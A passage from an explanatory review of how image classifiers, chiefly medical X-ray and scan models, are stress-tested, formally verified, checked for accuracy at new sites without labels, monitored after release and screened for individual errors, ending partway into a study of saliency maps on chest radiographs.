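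*TestifAI* predicts accuracy under larger combinations of alterations instead of testing them. If blur alone leaves accuracy at 90%, darkness at 80% and tilt at 70%, and the effects are independent, accuracy with all three should be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%. Because alterations often interact, Arif and colleagues measure accuracy on the original images, with each alteration alone and with each pair, for a total of 91 tests. They then train a second model on the results to predict the other 125.

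On four image tasks and one text task, more than 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy. In the region where all three alterations were strong, the predicted average was off by at most 10.9 points. The method cut the number of model runs by roughly 60% to 80%, but its predictions can be wrong when three alterations interact in a way that testing them in pairs does not reveal. Arif and colleagues suggest running some three-way tests if testers suspect this. The method also predicts only average accuracy, so it does not identify the individual images that fail.

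### Generating realistic alternatives

In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) generate counterfactual images, which estimate how a patient's image would have looked if, for example, another scanner had taken it. Their generator encodes the image as a set of numbers, changes the recorded scanner type and builds a new image from the same numbers. This should preserve the patient's anatomy and change only the features associated with the scanner. Simpler changes, such as adjusting an X-ray's brightness, do not reproduce the effect of a different scanner. Developers also often use these simpler changes in training, so a model may handle them better than it handles a real change of scanner.

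Pneumonia classifiers trained on chest X-rays from one type of scanner were tested on generated and real images from another. The change in performance on the generated images had a correlation of 0.93 with the change on the real ones, compared with 0.30 for sharpening, the best of the simple alterations. When both scanner and recorded sex changed, the correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.44.

The results for mammograms were weaker, with a correlation of 0.69. The generated images almost always predicted whether performance would rise or fall, but they underestimated some of the drops. For one scanner, the average error in the predicted change in AUC was 0.031, hardly better than the 0.033 from a simple brightness correction. A provider could use the method to compare models or choose scanners for further testing, but should not treat the result as a forecast of accuracy.

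The generator also needs training images from the target scanner, so it cannot imitate a scanner that has produced no images yet. These images don't need diagnoses, so the generator can reduce the work of labelling. It relies on assumptions about cause and effect. Changing the recorded sex, for example, may also change features that merely happened to differ between men and women in the training data. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) adds that generators usually need a lot of data, are sensitive to training choices and make the results harder to interpret. If a classifier fails on a generated image, the generator may have caused the failure. Stammel and colleagues leave an evaluation by radiologists to future work.

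Synthetic faces allow similar tests for border control. *GANDiff-FR* (Reaj, 2025) varied head angle, lighting and expression one at a time while keeping everything else the same, and attributed 42% of the residual bias to lighting. If a border gate showed the same pattern, better lighting might help more than a new model. The border agency would still have to confirm this with real travellers, because a generator may represent some groups' faces less accurately than others'.

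### Proving that no small change matters

Formal verification can prove, within narrow limits, that no failure exists, which a search cannot do. It usually starts from one image and a maximum change to each pixel. The software calculates the range of values that each layer of the network could produce for any permitted change. If the lowest possible score for the correct answer is above the highest possible score for every other answer, no permitted change can cause an error. If the ranges overlap, the software divides the problem into smaller parts and tries again, until it finds a proof, finds a failure or runs out of time.

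The proof covers every permitted change to an image, including those no tester would think of, but it applies only to that image, so each patient's X-ray requires a separate proof.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows the method's progress. The competition's tasks included a network with 138 million parameters. Its vision transformers, a common modern type of image model, had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of small photographs correctly. In the tasks for the transformers, each pixel could change by at most one brightness step out of 255.

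Even networks trained to make proofs easier can take too long to check. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per task, the leading verifier failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 tasks, and for a single network it failed on up to 14%. One network classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and for 66.0% the verifier could prove that the answer would stay correct after a change of two brightness steps. A version of this network for changes of eight steps classified 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove this for 35.5%. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports similar limits for networks that outline objects. For large networks and detailed images, formal methods either take too long or give ranges too wide to be useful.

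The permitted changes are also much smaller than those that occur in practice. One competition task covered camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, while a traveller at a passport gate may move several centimetres. Another obstacle, Gariel and colleagues note, is that some requirements, such as good performance in any weather, are difficult or impossible to write as a formal specification.

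Verification is more practical for small networks with a few numerical inputs. The competition includes networks with five inputs and 300 neurons that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. It also includes tasks that check whether an output always moves in the expected direction when an input rises. A school could ask for similar proof that better attendance, with everything else unchanged, never raises a student's predicted risk of failing.

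## Estimating accuracy at a new site without labels

A hospital considering an X-ray model can easily collect thousands of its own recent images, but specialists need time to establish the correct diagnosis for each. Exam boards with unmarked scripts and border agencies with unchecked photographs have the same problem. All three must judge whether the model will be accurate enough from its performance elsewhere and its outputs on their own cases. Several methods can estimate its accuracy, but each depends on an assumption that they cannot confirm without labels.

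### Why no method works in general

Suppose a model reports pneumonia whenever an X-ray shows a cloudy patch in the lung. Two hospitals each run it on 1,000 X-rays. In both sets, 200 images show a patch and 800 do not, and the sets are otherwise indistinguishable. At the first hospital, 180 of the 200 patients with a patch have pneumonia. At the second, only 100 do, because many patients have old tuberculosis scars that look the same on an X-ray. At both hospitals, 20 of the 800 patients without a patch have pneumonia.

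The model is right for 960 patients at the first hospital (96%) and 880 at the second (88%). The hospitals differ only in the diagnoses, so any method that uses only the images and the model's outputs must give both the same estimate. An estimate of 92% is wrong by 4 points at each, and any other estimate is wrong by more at one of them. Collecting more images does not help. If the diagnoses could differ without limit, the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%.

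Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that unlabelled data cannot determine a model's performance without an assumption linking the old site to the new one. *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift* (2025) also notes that methods for estimating performance without labels need assumptions about the type of shift.

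One common assumption is covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the same input has the same probability of each label at both sites. Another is label shift, the subject of *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025), where the mix of labels changes but inputs with the same label have the same distribution at both sites. Neither assumption holds for the two hospitals in the example.

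The choice of assumption can change the answer. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and 10% of patients at the original hospital have the disease. The model calls 12.5% of images positive there, but 20% at a new hospital. Under label shift, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so the share of patients with the disease at the new hospital is

(0.20 − 0.05) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 20%

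and the model's accuracy is 92%. But perhaps the disease is no more common, and a new scanner makes healthy lungs look cloudy. If 10% of patients have the disease and sensitivity is still 80%, the extra positive results are false alarms and the accuracy is 86%.

### Three kinds of estimate

**Reweighting by known attributes.** If the sites differ in recorded attributes, a tester can combine the old results according to the new site's mix of cases:

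estimated accuracy = Σ w_g × a_g

Here w_g is the share of the new site's cases in group g, and a_g is the model's accuracy on that group in the original test. In the example of 10,000 cases, this calculation gave 85.5% for a site where the weak subgroup made up 30% of cases. The estimate is correct only if the original test included every group and the attributes capture every change that affects accuracy.

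**Average thresholded confidence.** A simpler idea is to average the model's confidence scores, which gives the accuracy if they are well calibrated. But *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) notes that medical imaging models are often overconfident even when they are wrong. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a correction. The tester uses labelled cases from the original site to find a confidence level t such that

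share of cases with confidence above t = share of cases the model gets right

The estimated accuracy at the new site is the share of its unlabelled cases with confidence above t. For example, if the model was right on 900 of 1,000 original cases, t is the confidence level that 900 of the 1,000 exceed, say 0.82. If 3,320 of 4,000 new cases exceed 0.82, the estimated accuracy is 83%.

At the original site, the number of wrong predictions above the threshold t equals the number of correct predictions below it, so the two cancel out. The estimate is correct at the new site only if these numbers are also equal there. Thresholds can transfer badly, as they did between three hospitals in a chest X-ray study.

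**Disagreement between models.** A developer can train two networks on the same data from different random starting points and run both on the new cases. The share of cases on which they disagree serves as an estimate of the error rate. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it is easy to work out when this is correct. Whenever the networks disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is

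e = d/2 + s

where d is the share of cases on which they disagree and s is the share on which both are wrong. The estimate e = d is therefore correct only if s = d/2. If the networks disagree on 8% of cases, the estimated error rate is 8%, which assumes that both are wrong on 4%. If both rely on the same shortcut and are wrong together on 15%, the true error rate is 19%.

### How the estimates compare in recent tests

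*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) cites earlier work on these ideas, including work on disagreement from 2004 and a reweighting method, Mandoline, from 2021. Two comparisons from 2026 tested the main types of estimate. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 18 tests with everyday photographs, satellite images and handwritten digits. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues trained a model to recognise seven types of skin lesion and applied it to images from seven other collections. The table shows the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy, in percentage points.

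| Estimate | 18 non-medical tests | Seven skin-lesion collections |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 14.9 | Not tested |
| Reweighting | 13.8 | Not tested |
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 20.8 |
| Average confidence, minus its excess at the original site | 12.7 | 15.3 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| Each paper's own new method | 6.5 | 3.9 |

Garg and colleagues reported in 2022 that their estimates were two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. On the skin lesions, thresholding still cut the error of plain average confidence by a factor of 2.5, but in the 18 non-medical tests the factor was only about 1.5. None of those tests used patient data, so the result for reweighting is weak evidence of how well it would work in hospitals that can reweight by scanner type or age.

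No method was best in every test. With handwritten digits, the accuracy estimate from average confidence was off by 2.0 points, the one from thresholded confidence by 10.3 and the one from the new method of Li, Zhao and colleagues by 12.4. With unfamiliar kinds of animals, the new method was off by 5.4 points, thresholded confidence by 11.1 and average confidence by 22.1. A hospital cannot tell from unlabelled images which of these situations it is in.

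The new method compares the model's predictions with a blend of those predictions and the output of a second, general-purpose model trained on a wide range of images and captions. Replacing the second model's output with random numbers raised the average error only from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Much of the method's accuracy therefore seems to come from its threshold, which works similarly to Garg and colleagues' threshold, rather than from the second model.

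Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues instead set a separate correction for each class that the model predicts. Models trained mostly on common classes tend to be overconfident about those and underconfident about rare ones, so a single correction can be wrong for both. Their tool, MOVAL, also averages several estimates. Its error on the skin-lesion collections averaged 3.9 points with a standard deviation of 3.8, so the error for some collections was much larger.

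MOVAL can also estimate measures other than accuracy, but with larger errors. Across the skin-lesion task and two sets of everyday photographs, its estimates were wrong by an average of 3.1 points for accuracy, 15.8 for sensitivity and 24.1 for precision. A screening programme that needs a sensitivity of 85% could not rely on sensitivity estimates with errors this large.

MOVAL is designed for changes in scanner or imaging protocol. It works best if both sites label cases in the same way, serve similar patients and see each disease at similar rates. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues recommend a manual review if the estimated performance is too low or if different confidence scores lead to very different estimates. For severe shifts, they recommend using a small labelled sample.

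### The suitability filter

Often a hospital needs a decision more than a number. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, test whether accuracy on a user's unlabelled data is lower than in the original test by more than a permitted margin m. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each case, the software calculates 12 signals from the model's output, such as its highest probability and the gap between its two highest raw scores.
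2. The provider uses a separate set of labelled cases to fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that converts the signals into a probability that the prediction is correct.
3. The software averages these probabilities over the original test data and over the user's data. Each average is an estimate of accuracy.
4. A statistical test compares the two averages.

The test starts from the assumption that the model is unsuitable and requires evidence against it. With averages μ, standard deviations σ and sample sizes n, the test statistic is

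t = (μ_user + m − μ_test) / √(σ²_user/n_user + σ²_test/n_test)

The filter returns "suitable" if t is above about 1.65, the cutoff for a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Suppose the averages are 90% for 2,000 test cases and 88% for 1,000 user cases, with standard deviations of 20 and 22 points and a margin of 5 points. Then t is about 3.6, so the result is "suitable". With only 100 user cases, t is about 1.3, so the result is "inconclusive".

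Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on satellite images, microscope images of cells and online comments, with a margin of zero. On satellite images from later years, 91.9% of its decisions were correct, and it wrongly approved 1.8% of the cases in which accuracy had fallen. Accuracy fell by more than 3 points in about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments with satellite images, and the filter approved the model in none of those cases. But the experiments reused three trained models and 46 overlapping groups of images, so they are much weaker evidence than 8,400 independent tests would be.

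The 5% limit on wrong approvals also holds only if the estimated probabilities are equally well calibrated at both sites. Pouget and colleagues show that no guarantee is possible without some knowledge of the calibration error, and in their experiments the filter often overestimated accuracy on the user's data. This did limited harm when the margin was zero, because the estimates still fell when accuracy fell. Overestimation matters more with a positive margin. If accuracy drops by 8 points but the estimate drops by only 4, a filter with a 5-point margin may wrongly approve the model. In an experiment with that margin, poor calibration increased the rate of wrong approvals.

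Their remedy is to label a few of the user's cases and adjust the margin:

m′ = m + Δ_test − Δ_user

Each Δ is the estimated accuracy minus the actual accuracy on labelled cases. Suppose estimated and actual accuracy are both 90% on the test data, but at the new hospital the estimate is 86% and accuracy on the labelled cases is 81%. Then Δ_user is 5 points, and a permitted margin of 5 shrinks to zero. The estimated drop of 4 points now exceeds the margin, which is the right result because accuracy has fallen by 9. The paper does not specify how many labelled cases this requires, and its main experiments did not use the adjustment.

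The filter tests only overall accuracy. It is not designed for label shift, and it cannot show that a model works for every group of patients.

### Monitoring a model after release

Data can also change after a hospital starts using a model. Software that raises an alarm at every change would often interrupt staff needlessly, because many changes do not affect accuracy. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) try to detect only the harmful changes. Their method, D3M, measures how much alternative versions of a model disagree with the original.

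The network's last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case, rather than a single set. The software can draw many alternative sets of answers from this range without retraining the network. For a batch of m cases, it calculates the largest disagreement between any alternative and the model's usual answers:

φ = max over k of (number of cases where alternative k differs from the model) / m

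Before release, the developer repeats this on 1,000 batches from the original site, with 5,000 alternatives each time, to learn how large φ normally is. After release, the software raises an alarm if φ for a new batch exceeds, say, the 95th percentile of these values. The hospital does not need the original training data, which may contain other patients' records.

The method can ignore a harmless shift because the alternatives should all fit the original data about as well as the model does. If the hospital starts to receive more patients of a kind that the training data covered well, the alternatives still agree. They disagree on cases where the training data did not determine the answer, and the model is more likely to be wrong on those cases.

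Nguyen and colleagues prove that an idealised version of D3M keeps false alarms near the chosen rate and detects harmful shifts if it receives enough cases. The proof assumes that the same input has the same correct label before and after the change, so the method would not detect the tuberculosis scars in the two-hospital example. It can also fail when the alternatives disagree more on the original data than on the new data. The chance of an alarm is then barely above the false alarm rate, however many cases the hospital collects. A more accurate original model makes this failure less likely.

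The clinical test used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, with 900 features per patient, to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 performed almost as well in later half-year periods up to 2021, and D3M raised few false alarms compared with other methods. A second model, trained on patients aged 18 to 52, performed clearly worse as the share of patients over 85 increased. D3M and all the other methods detected this decline, but the test was easy because the two age groups are very different, with death rates of 0.8% and 7.8%.

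The next table shows how often Nguyen and colleagues detected a known drop in performance on two other medical datasets. For heart disease, they trained the model on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and tested it on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The other task was to find cancer in images of lymph nodes from a new hospital.

| Cases in a batch | Heart disease | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|
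| 10 | 38% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 100% |

These rates are probably too favourable for a new hospital. The researchers counted only training runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on the original data, and chose settings partly for how well they detected the shift. A hospital can check the false alarm rate in advance, but it cannot tune the software to a shift that has not happened yet. The heart disease results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for batches of 50.

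Even at a false alarm rate of 5%, a hospital that checks one batch a week should expect two or three false alarms a year. An alarm also does not show how far accuracy has fallen, so someone has to label recent cases to find out.

### Adding a small labelled sample

A random sample of local cases with correct labels removes the need to assume what has shifted. About 300 cases are enough to measure overall accuracy to within roughly 4 points if the model is right about 85% of the time. A hospital could proceed as follows:

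1. Set the minimum acceptable accuracy and sensitivity before looking at any results.
2. Collect several thousand recent cases and compare their recorded attributes with those in the original test. Any scanner or patient group missing from that test needs labelled cases of its own.
3. Calculate at least two label-free estimates, such as a reweighted accuracy and average thresholded confidence. If they are low or far apart, investigate before going further. High estimates are not enough to approve the model.
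4. Draw 300 cases at random and ask specialists to label them without seeing the model's output.
5. Check the first 50. If the model should be 90% accurate but gets ten or more wrong, stop. A model that really is 90% accurate has about a 2% chance of failing this check, while one that is 70% accurate has a 96% chance.
6. If the model passes, label the rest and combine the results with the label-free estimate.

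*Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* describes methods that combine many model predictions with a few reliable labels. One that suits step 6 is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs an estimated probability of correctness for each case, which the suitability filter can supply. The combined estimate is

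accuracy = P_all − (P_labelled − A_labelled)

P_all is the average estimated probability over the unlabelled cases, P_labelled is the same average over the labelled cases, and A_labelled is the model's actual accuracy on them. The formula subtracts the term in brackets, which measures how much the label-free estimate overstates accuracy.

Suppose P_all is 88% for 5,000 unlabelled cases. For the 300 labelled cases, the average estimated probability is 87%, but the model gets only 249 right, or 83%. The combined estimate is 88 − (87 − 83) = 84%. If the estimated probabilities have a correlation of about 0.4 with actual correctness, the 95% margin of error is about 3.9 points, compared with 4.3 for the labelled cases alone. The unlabelled cases add only about as much precision as 60 extra labels would. The combined estimate is still right on average even if the probabilities are badly calibrated,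 because the labelled sample corrects it.

Estimating sensitivity requires a larger sample. If 10% of patients have the disease, 300 random cases include only about 30 who have it, and if the model detects 24 of them, the interval for its sensitivity runs from 63% to 90%. A margin of 6 points would require about 1,700 random cases, as it did for portable X-rays. The hospital can find patients with the disease faster by searching its records for confirmed diagnoses, but this may leave out mild cases that doctors missed. Estimating accuracy separately for each group requires about 300 cases per group. By the rule of three, 300 cases are also far too few to estimate the rate of rare errors, such as a border gate accepting the wrong person.

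After release, the hospital could label 50 random cases a month in addition to running a disagreement monitor and doing any monitoring that regulators require. The monthly sample can reveal changes in the diagnoses themselves, which the monitor cannot detect. If the monitor raises an alarm, staff can label more cases without waiting for the next sample.

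## Predicting which individual decisions are wrong

A hospital that knows a model's overall accuracy still needs something like a confidence score for each prediction to find the individual errors. A useful score ranks most of the wrong predictions below the right ones, so a doctor can check the lowest-scoring cases. Researchers have proposed many such scores, but few are reliably better than the probability a model already assigns to its own answer.

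### Five signals and how to compute them

The simplest score is the highest class probability. A classifier's last layer produces a raw score z for each possible answer, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for pneumonia, another disease and no disease give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, so the confidence score is 67%. If a yes-or-no finding has its own decision threshold, the probability's distance from that threshold is more useful. With a threshold of 10%, a probability of 12% is only just positive, while 50% is clearly positive.

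A model's confidence score needs no extra computation, but it can be high when the model has no basis for an answer. *MRI-Based Deep Learning Tools for MGMT Promoter Methylation Detection* cites a network for recognising handwritten digits that gave an answer with 91% confidence when its input was random noise.

Disagreement between separately trained networks can also reveal individual cases where the prediction is doubtful. An ensemble averages the networks' probabilities, so disagreement lowers its confidence. For example, if three networks give pneumonia probabilities of 90%, 85% and 20%, the average is 65%. Monte Carlo dropout is a version that takes less computation. It runs one network many times, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and averages the results.

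Another signal is whether the answer survives small changes to the input. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, make six mild changes to each image, such as a rotation of 2 degrees or a slight blur. Their consistency score is

C = ½S + ½(1 − D)

S is the share of changes that leave the answer the same, and D is the average change in the highest class probability. If five of the six changes leave the answer the same and the probability moves by 0.10 on average, C is about 0.87.

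Software can also measure how far the network's internal vector for a new case is from the vectors for the nearest training examples. A large distance suggests that the training data contained few similar cases.

Finally, developers can train a second model to predict the first model's errors. It may be a small addition to the network or a logistic regression that combines several signals, like the one in the suitability filter. Training it requires examples of errors, and a network that fits its training data almost perfectly makes few errors on that data, so developers need separate labelled cases.

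### Why stable answers can still be wrong

Kalita and Singh tested how well each score separates correct from wrong predictions. The usual measure is an error-detection AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, the average AUC was 0.876 for the highest class probability and 0.819 for the consistency score. The consistency score also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

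They also proved an inequality that helps to explain this. Let γ be the gap between the two highest raw scores, and Δ the list of changes in the raw scores when the image changes. The answer can change only if

γ ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of Δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With a gap of 4, the length must be at least 2.8. Answers with a small gap therefore change most easily, but a small gap already means low confidence. The consistency score adds information only if wrong predictions move further than correct ones with the same gap. They hardly did: among predictions with similar gaps, the size of the movement had an error-detection AUC of 0.515, close to chance.

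A model can also be stable because it makes the same mistake every time. On retinal scans, the networks' answers stayed the same in more than 90% of the checks but were correct for fewer than two-thirds of the scans.

The consistency score did help when something had distorted the model's confidence. In one test, an attacker caused errors by changing each pixel by at most 2 brightness steps out of 255. The consistency score separated normal from attacked images with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the highest class probability. An AUC below 0.5 means that the attacked images usually had the higher confidence. The consistency score also outperformed the gap between raw scores on noisy photographs, but not under other kinds of distribution shift.

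### Why an unusual input is not the same as an error

A detector of unusual inputs flags cases unlike the training data, which are not always the cases a model gets wrong. Even a perfect detector would miss the error if a model misread a hairline fracture on a standard X-ray, because the image is ordinary. It would also flag an X-ray from a new scanner even if the model correctly identified a large, obvious fracture.

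Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared confidence-based and distance-based methods on everyday photographs under 77 distribution shifts. For one vision transformer, the highest class probability detected errors with an average AUC of 0.854. A score based on the distance to the nearest training examples averaged 0.494, and a related distance measure averaged 0.423, which is worse than guessing.

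Good calibration does not solve the problem either, because it means the probabilities are the right size, but detecting errors depends on their order. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* describes a model for digestive tract images that was poorly calibrated on data from a new source. Temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by the same number, reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 17.2 to 3.6 percentage points, but the model's AUC for the diagnosis stayed at 0.723.

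Numerical predictions, such as exam marks, raise a similar difficulty. Thiagarajan, Anirudh and colleagues (2023) point out in *PAGER* that a model can be consistently wrong, so low uncertainty does not guarantee a small error. Their method therefore combines two checks. The first predicts each new case relative to several training examples and measures how much the predictions differ. The second reverses the roles and measures how well the model recovers a training example's known answer from the new case. Cases that do badly on both checks go into the highest of four risk groups.

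### The risk–coverage curve, with ten cases

The error-detection AUC does not measure how many errors the model makes. The risk–coverage curve reflects both the number of errors and where they fall in the model's confidence ranking. Testers sort the cases from most to least confident and let the model answer only the first, then the first two, and so on. The curve plots the error rate among the answered cases against coverage, the share of cases answered. The area under the curve is the average of these error rates, and lower is better.

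Suppose two models each answer ten cases, and each model's answers are ranked by confidence. Model A is wrong on its most and least confident cases, while Model B is wrong on the cases ranked fourth, fifth and sixth.

| Cases answered | A: wrong answers | A: error rate | B: wrong answers | B: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 0 | 0% |
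| 4 | 1 | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 2 | 40% |
| 6 | 1 | 17% | 3 | 50% |
| 7 | 1 | 14% | 3 | 43% |
| 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 9 | 1 | 11% | 3 | 33% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 3 | 30% |
| Area (average error rate) | | 30.3% | | 25.9% |

Model B has the better area, although it makes more errors and sorts them less well (its error-detection AUC is 0.43, compared with 0.50 for model A). *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) attributes this flaw to the denominator, which grows as more decisions are included. Model A's first error counts as 1 out of 1, then 1 out of 2, then 1 out of 3, and so on. In total it adds 29.3 percentage points to the area, while the error in last place adds only 1.

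Their correction divides the number of wrong answers by all ten cases at every step. For model A this gives 10% nine times and then 20%, an average of 11%. For model B the average is 18%, so model A now comes out ahead. The new measure is the average share of all cases that the model answers wrongly without abstaining. In a large test set it equals

(1 − AUC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

where a is accuracy and AUC is the error-detection AUC. Improving either one while the other stays the same therefore always lowers the result.

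The correction changed which methods ranked in the top three on five of the six datasets Traub and colleagues tested. In one comparison on small photographs, a few very confident errors had made the better method look worse. The images behind those errors had ambiguous or wrong labels, so the original measure may penalize a model for mistakes in the labels.

A hospital that has already decided how many cases the model will answer can still use the original curve to read off the error rate among those cases. The flaw arises when someone averages the whole curve to compare methods.

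### The medical benchmark of silent failures

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, and none of the advanced scores consistently beat the highest class probability. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) extended the comparison to distribution shifts, using chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, microscope images of cells and CT scans of lung nodules. It created the shifts by altering images and by holding back whole hospitals, laboratory batches or subtypes of disease from training.

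The table shows the area under the risk–coverage curve, in per cent, for some of their results. ConfidNet adds a component that learns to predict the network's errors. DeepGamblers trains the network with the option not to answer, and DeVries and Taylor's method trains it to output a separate confidence score.

| Score | Chest X-rays, new source | Skin, new clinic | Skin, new subtypes | Cells, new batches | Lung nodules, new subtypes |
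|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 23.1 | 0.80 | 49.3 | 32.4 | 12.1 |
| The same, averaged with dropout | 22.1 | 0.80 | 49.3 | 31.8 | 11.5 |
| ConfidNet | 22.8 | 0.81 | 51.1 | 61.9 | 15.7 |
| DeepGamblers | 32.8 | 1.32 | 46.8 | 38.1 | 15.0 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 23.5 | 0.88 | 45.5 | 51.4 | 20.2 |

No published method beat using the highest class probability as the confidence score across all the sources of failure. Averaging over dropout runs performed best overall, but only by a small margin. The method of DeVries and Taylor performed best on skin images from one clinic but poorly on those from another, so success at one new site is weak evidence of success at the next.

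Differences between scores were often smaller than the effect of the shift. For skin lesions, the area for the highest class probability rose from 0.5% without a shift to 49.3% with new subtypes. A different score could not fix a classifier that had never learned those subtypes. The benchmark used the original area measure, so scores with similar results might change rank under Traub and colleagues' correction.

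### What later methods have added

Shin and Kim's method, Canary, is the strongest later challenger. It starts from their finding that most distance measures repeat what the class probability already contains, because both depend on the features that separate one class from another. Canary removes the 512 main directions of variation from the network's internal vectors and uses what is left. The procedure is as follows:

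1. Store the remaining vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly, sorted by class.
2. For a new image, measure the distance to the 100th nearest stored vector in the predicted class.
3. Convert this distance into s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images with a greater distance. Convert the highest class probability in the same way into s_m, which is higher for more confident images.
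4. Combine them as w × ln s_m + (1 − w) × ln s_r, with a weight w chosen on ordinary validation images.

Suppose w is 0.9. An image with s_m = 0.6 and s_r = 0.02 scores −0.85, while one with s_m = 0.5 and s_r = 0.5 scores −0.69. Canary rates the second image as more trustworthy even though its class probability is lower, because the first is very unusual for its predicted class.

Across five networks and 77 shifts each, Canary matched or beat the highest class probability in 382 of 385 comparisons on the area under the risk–coverage curve, after subtracting the lowest area possible at the model's error rate. It did so in 379 comparisons on the error-detection AUC, where its largest loss was 0.0002. No earlier method in the comparison was this consistent, but the average gains were small. The AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 for one network, 0.853 to 0.858 for another and 0.832 to 0.841 for a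 third. Gains were largest where the class probability predicted errors poorly, so a developer can roughly estimate the benefit from a test on ordinary images.

Shin and Kim did not test Canary on medical images, so it has not been shown to beat the class probability on them. It also cannot detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class, as could happen with a subtle cancer that resembles healthy tissue. To use Canary, a hospital needs the network's internal vectors, which the supplier of a finished product may not provide.

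Results for segmentation, where a model outlines objects, are mixed. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, tested ways to predict which outlined regions in street scenes match no real object of the same class. In one comparison, a specialised predictor had a slightly higher AUC than a simpler one based on each region's size, shape and class probabilities (0.842 versus 0.838). But among the 90% of regions that each predictor scored as most reliable, the failure rate was 24.7% for the specialised predictor and 24.5% for the simpler one. The AUC pooled all regions, while the failure rate gave every image equal weight. Developers should therefore test a score on the decision it will be used to make.

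A model can miss a tumour entirely and still report high confidence. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* compared three models on scans from other sources. When they missed the tumour entirely, two of them had an average confidence of 0.41 to 0.46, but the third, a transformer, averaged about 0.98. On one dataset, the transformer also placed a median of 24.5% of its predicted tumour volume outside the liver, compared with 0.3% for the other two. Checking whether a predicted tumour lies inside the liver could therefore catch some errors that the confidence score misses.

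### A test of 303,768 decisions per model

Many suppliers show a saliency map beside a prediction. This heatmap marks the parts of the image that contributed most to the answer, in the hope that a doctor will notice when the model relied on the wrong place. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether the maps help detect individual errors.

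The researchers trained two networks on chest X-rays from the NIH. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network, which builds its answer from small local patterns, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. They then tested both on 21,834 other NIH images, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each pairing of an image with a possible finding counted as one decision. With 12 findings for the NIH and Hanoi images and eight for Stanford, each model made 303,768 decisions, 86% of them on NIH images. Groups of three or five radiologists agreed on the labels for the Stanford and Hanoi images, while a program extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

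The networks still ranked patients well at the new hospitals. On the eight findings common to Stanford and the NIH, DenseNet's average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. On the ten findings with enough cases in Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893, perhaps because the labels there were cleaner.

The decision thresholds, which the researchers had set on NIH images, transferred much less well. DenseNet's sensitivity for edema, or fluid in the lungs, fell from 0.424 at the NIH to 0.008 at Stanford, where it found one of 121 cases. The transformer found none. For an enlarged heart, DenseNet's sensitivity fell from 0.409 to 0.136. DenseNet's AUC at Stanford was still above 0.82 for both findings, which means that sick patients tended to score higher than the others, but few reached the threshold. A hospital could correct much of this drop in sensitivity by choosing new thresholds on its own labelled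 images.

To test the saliency maps, Chapagai and colleagues calculated how strongly each one concentrated on the chest:

E = (share of the heat inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest occupies)

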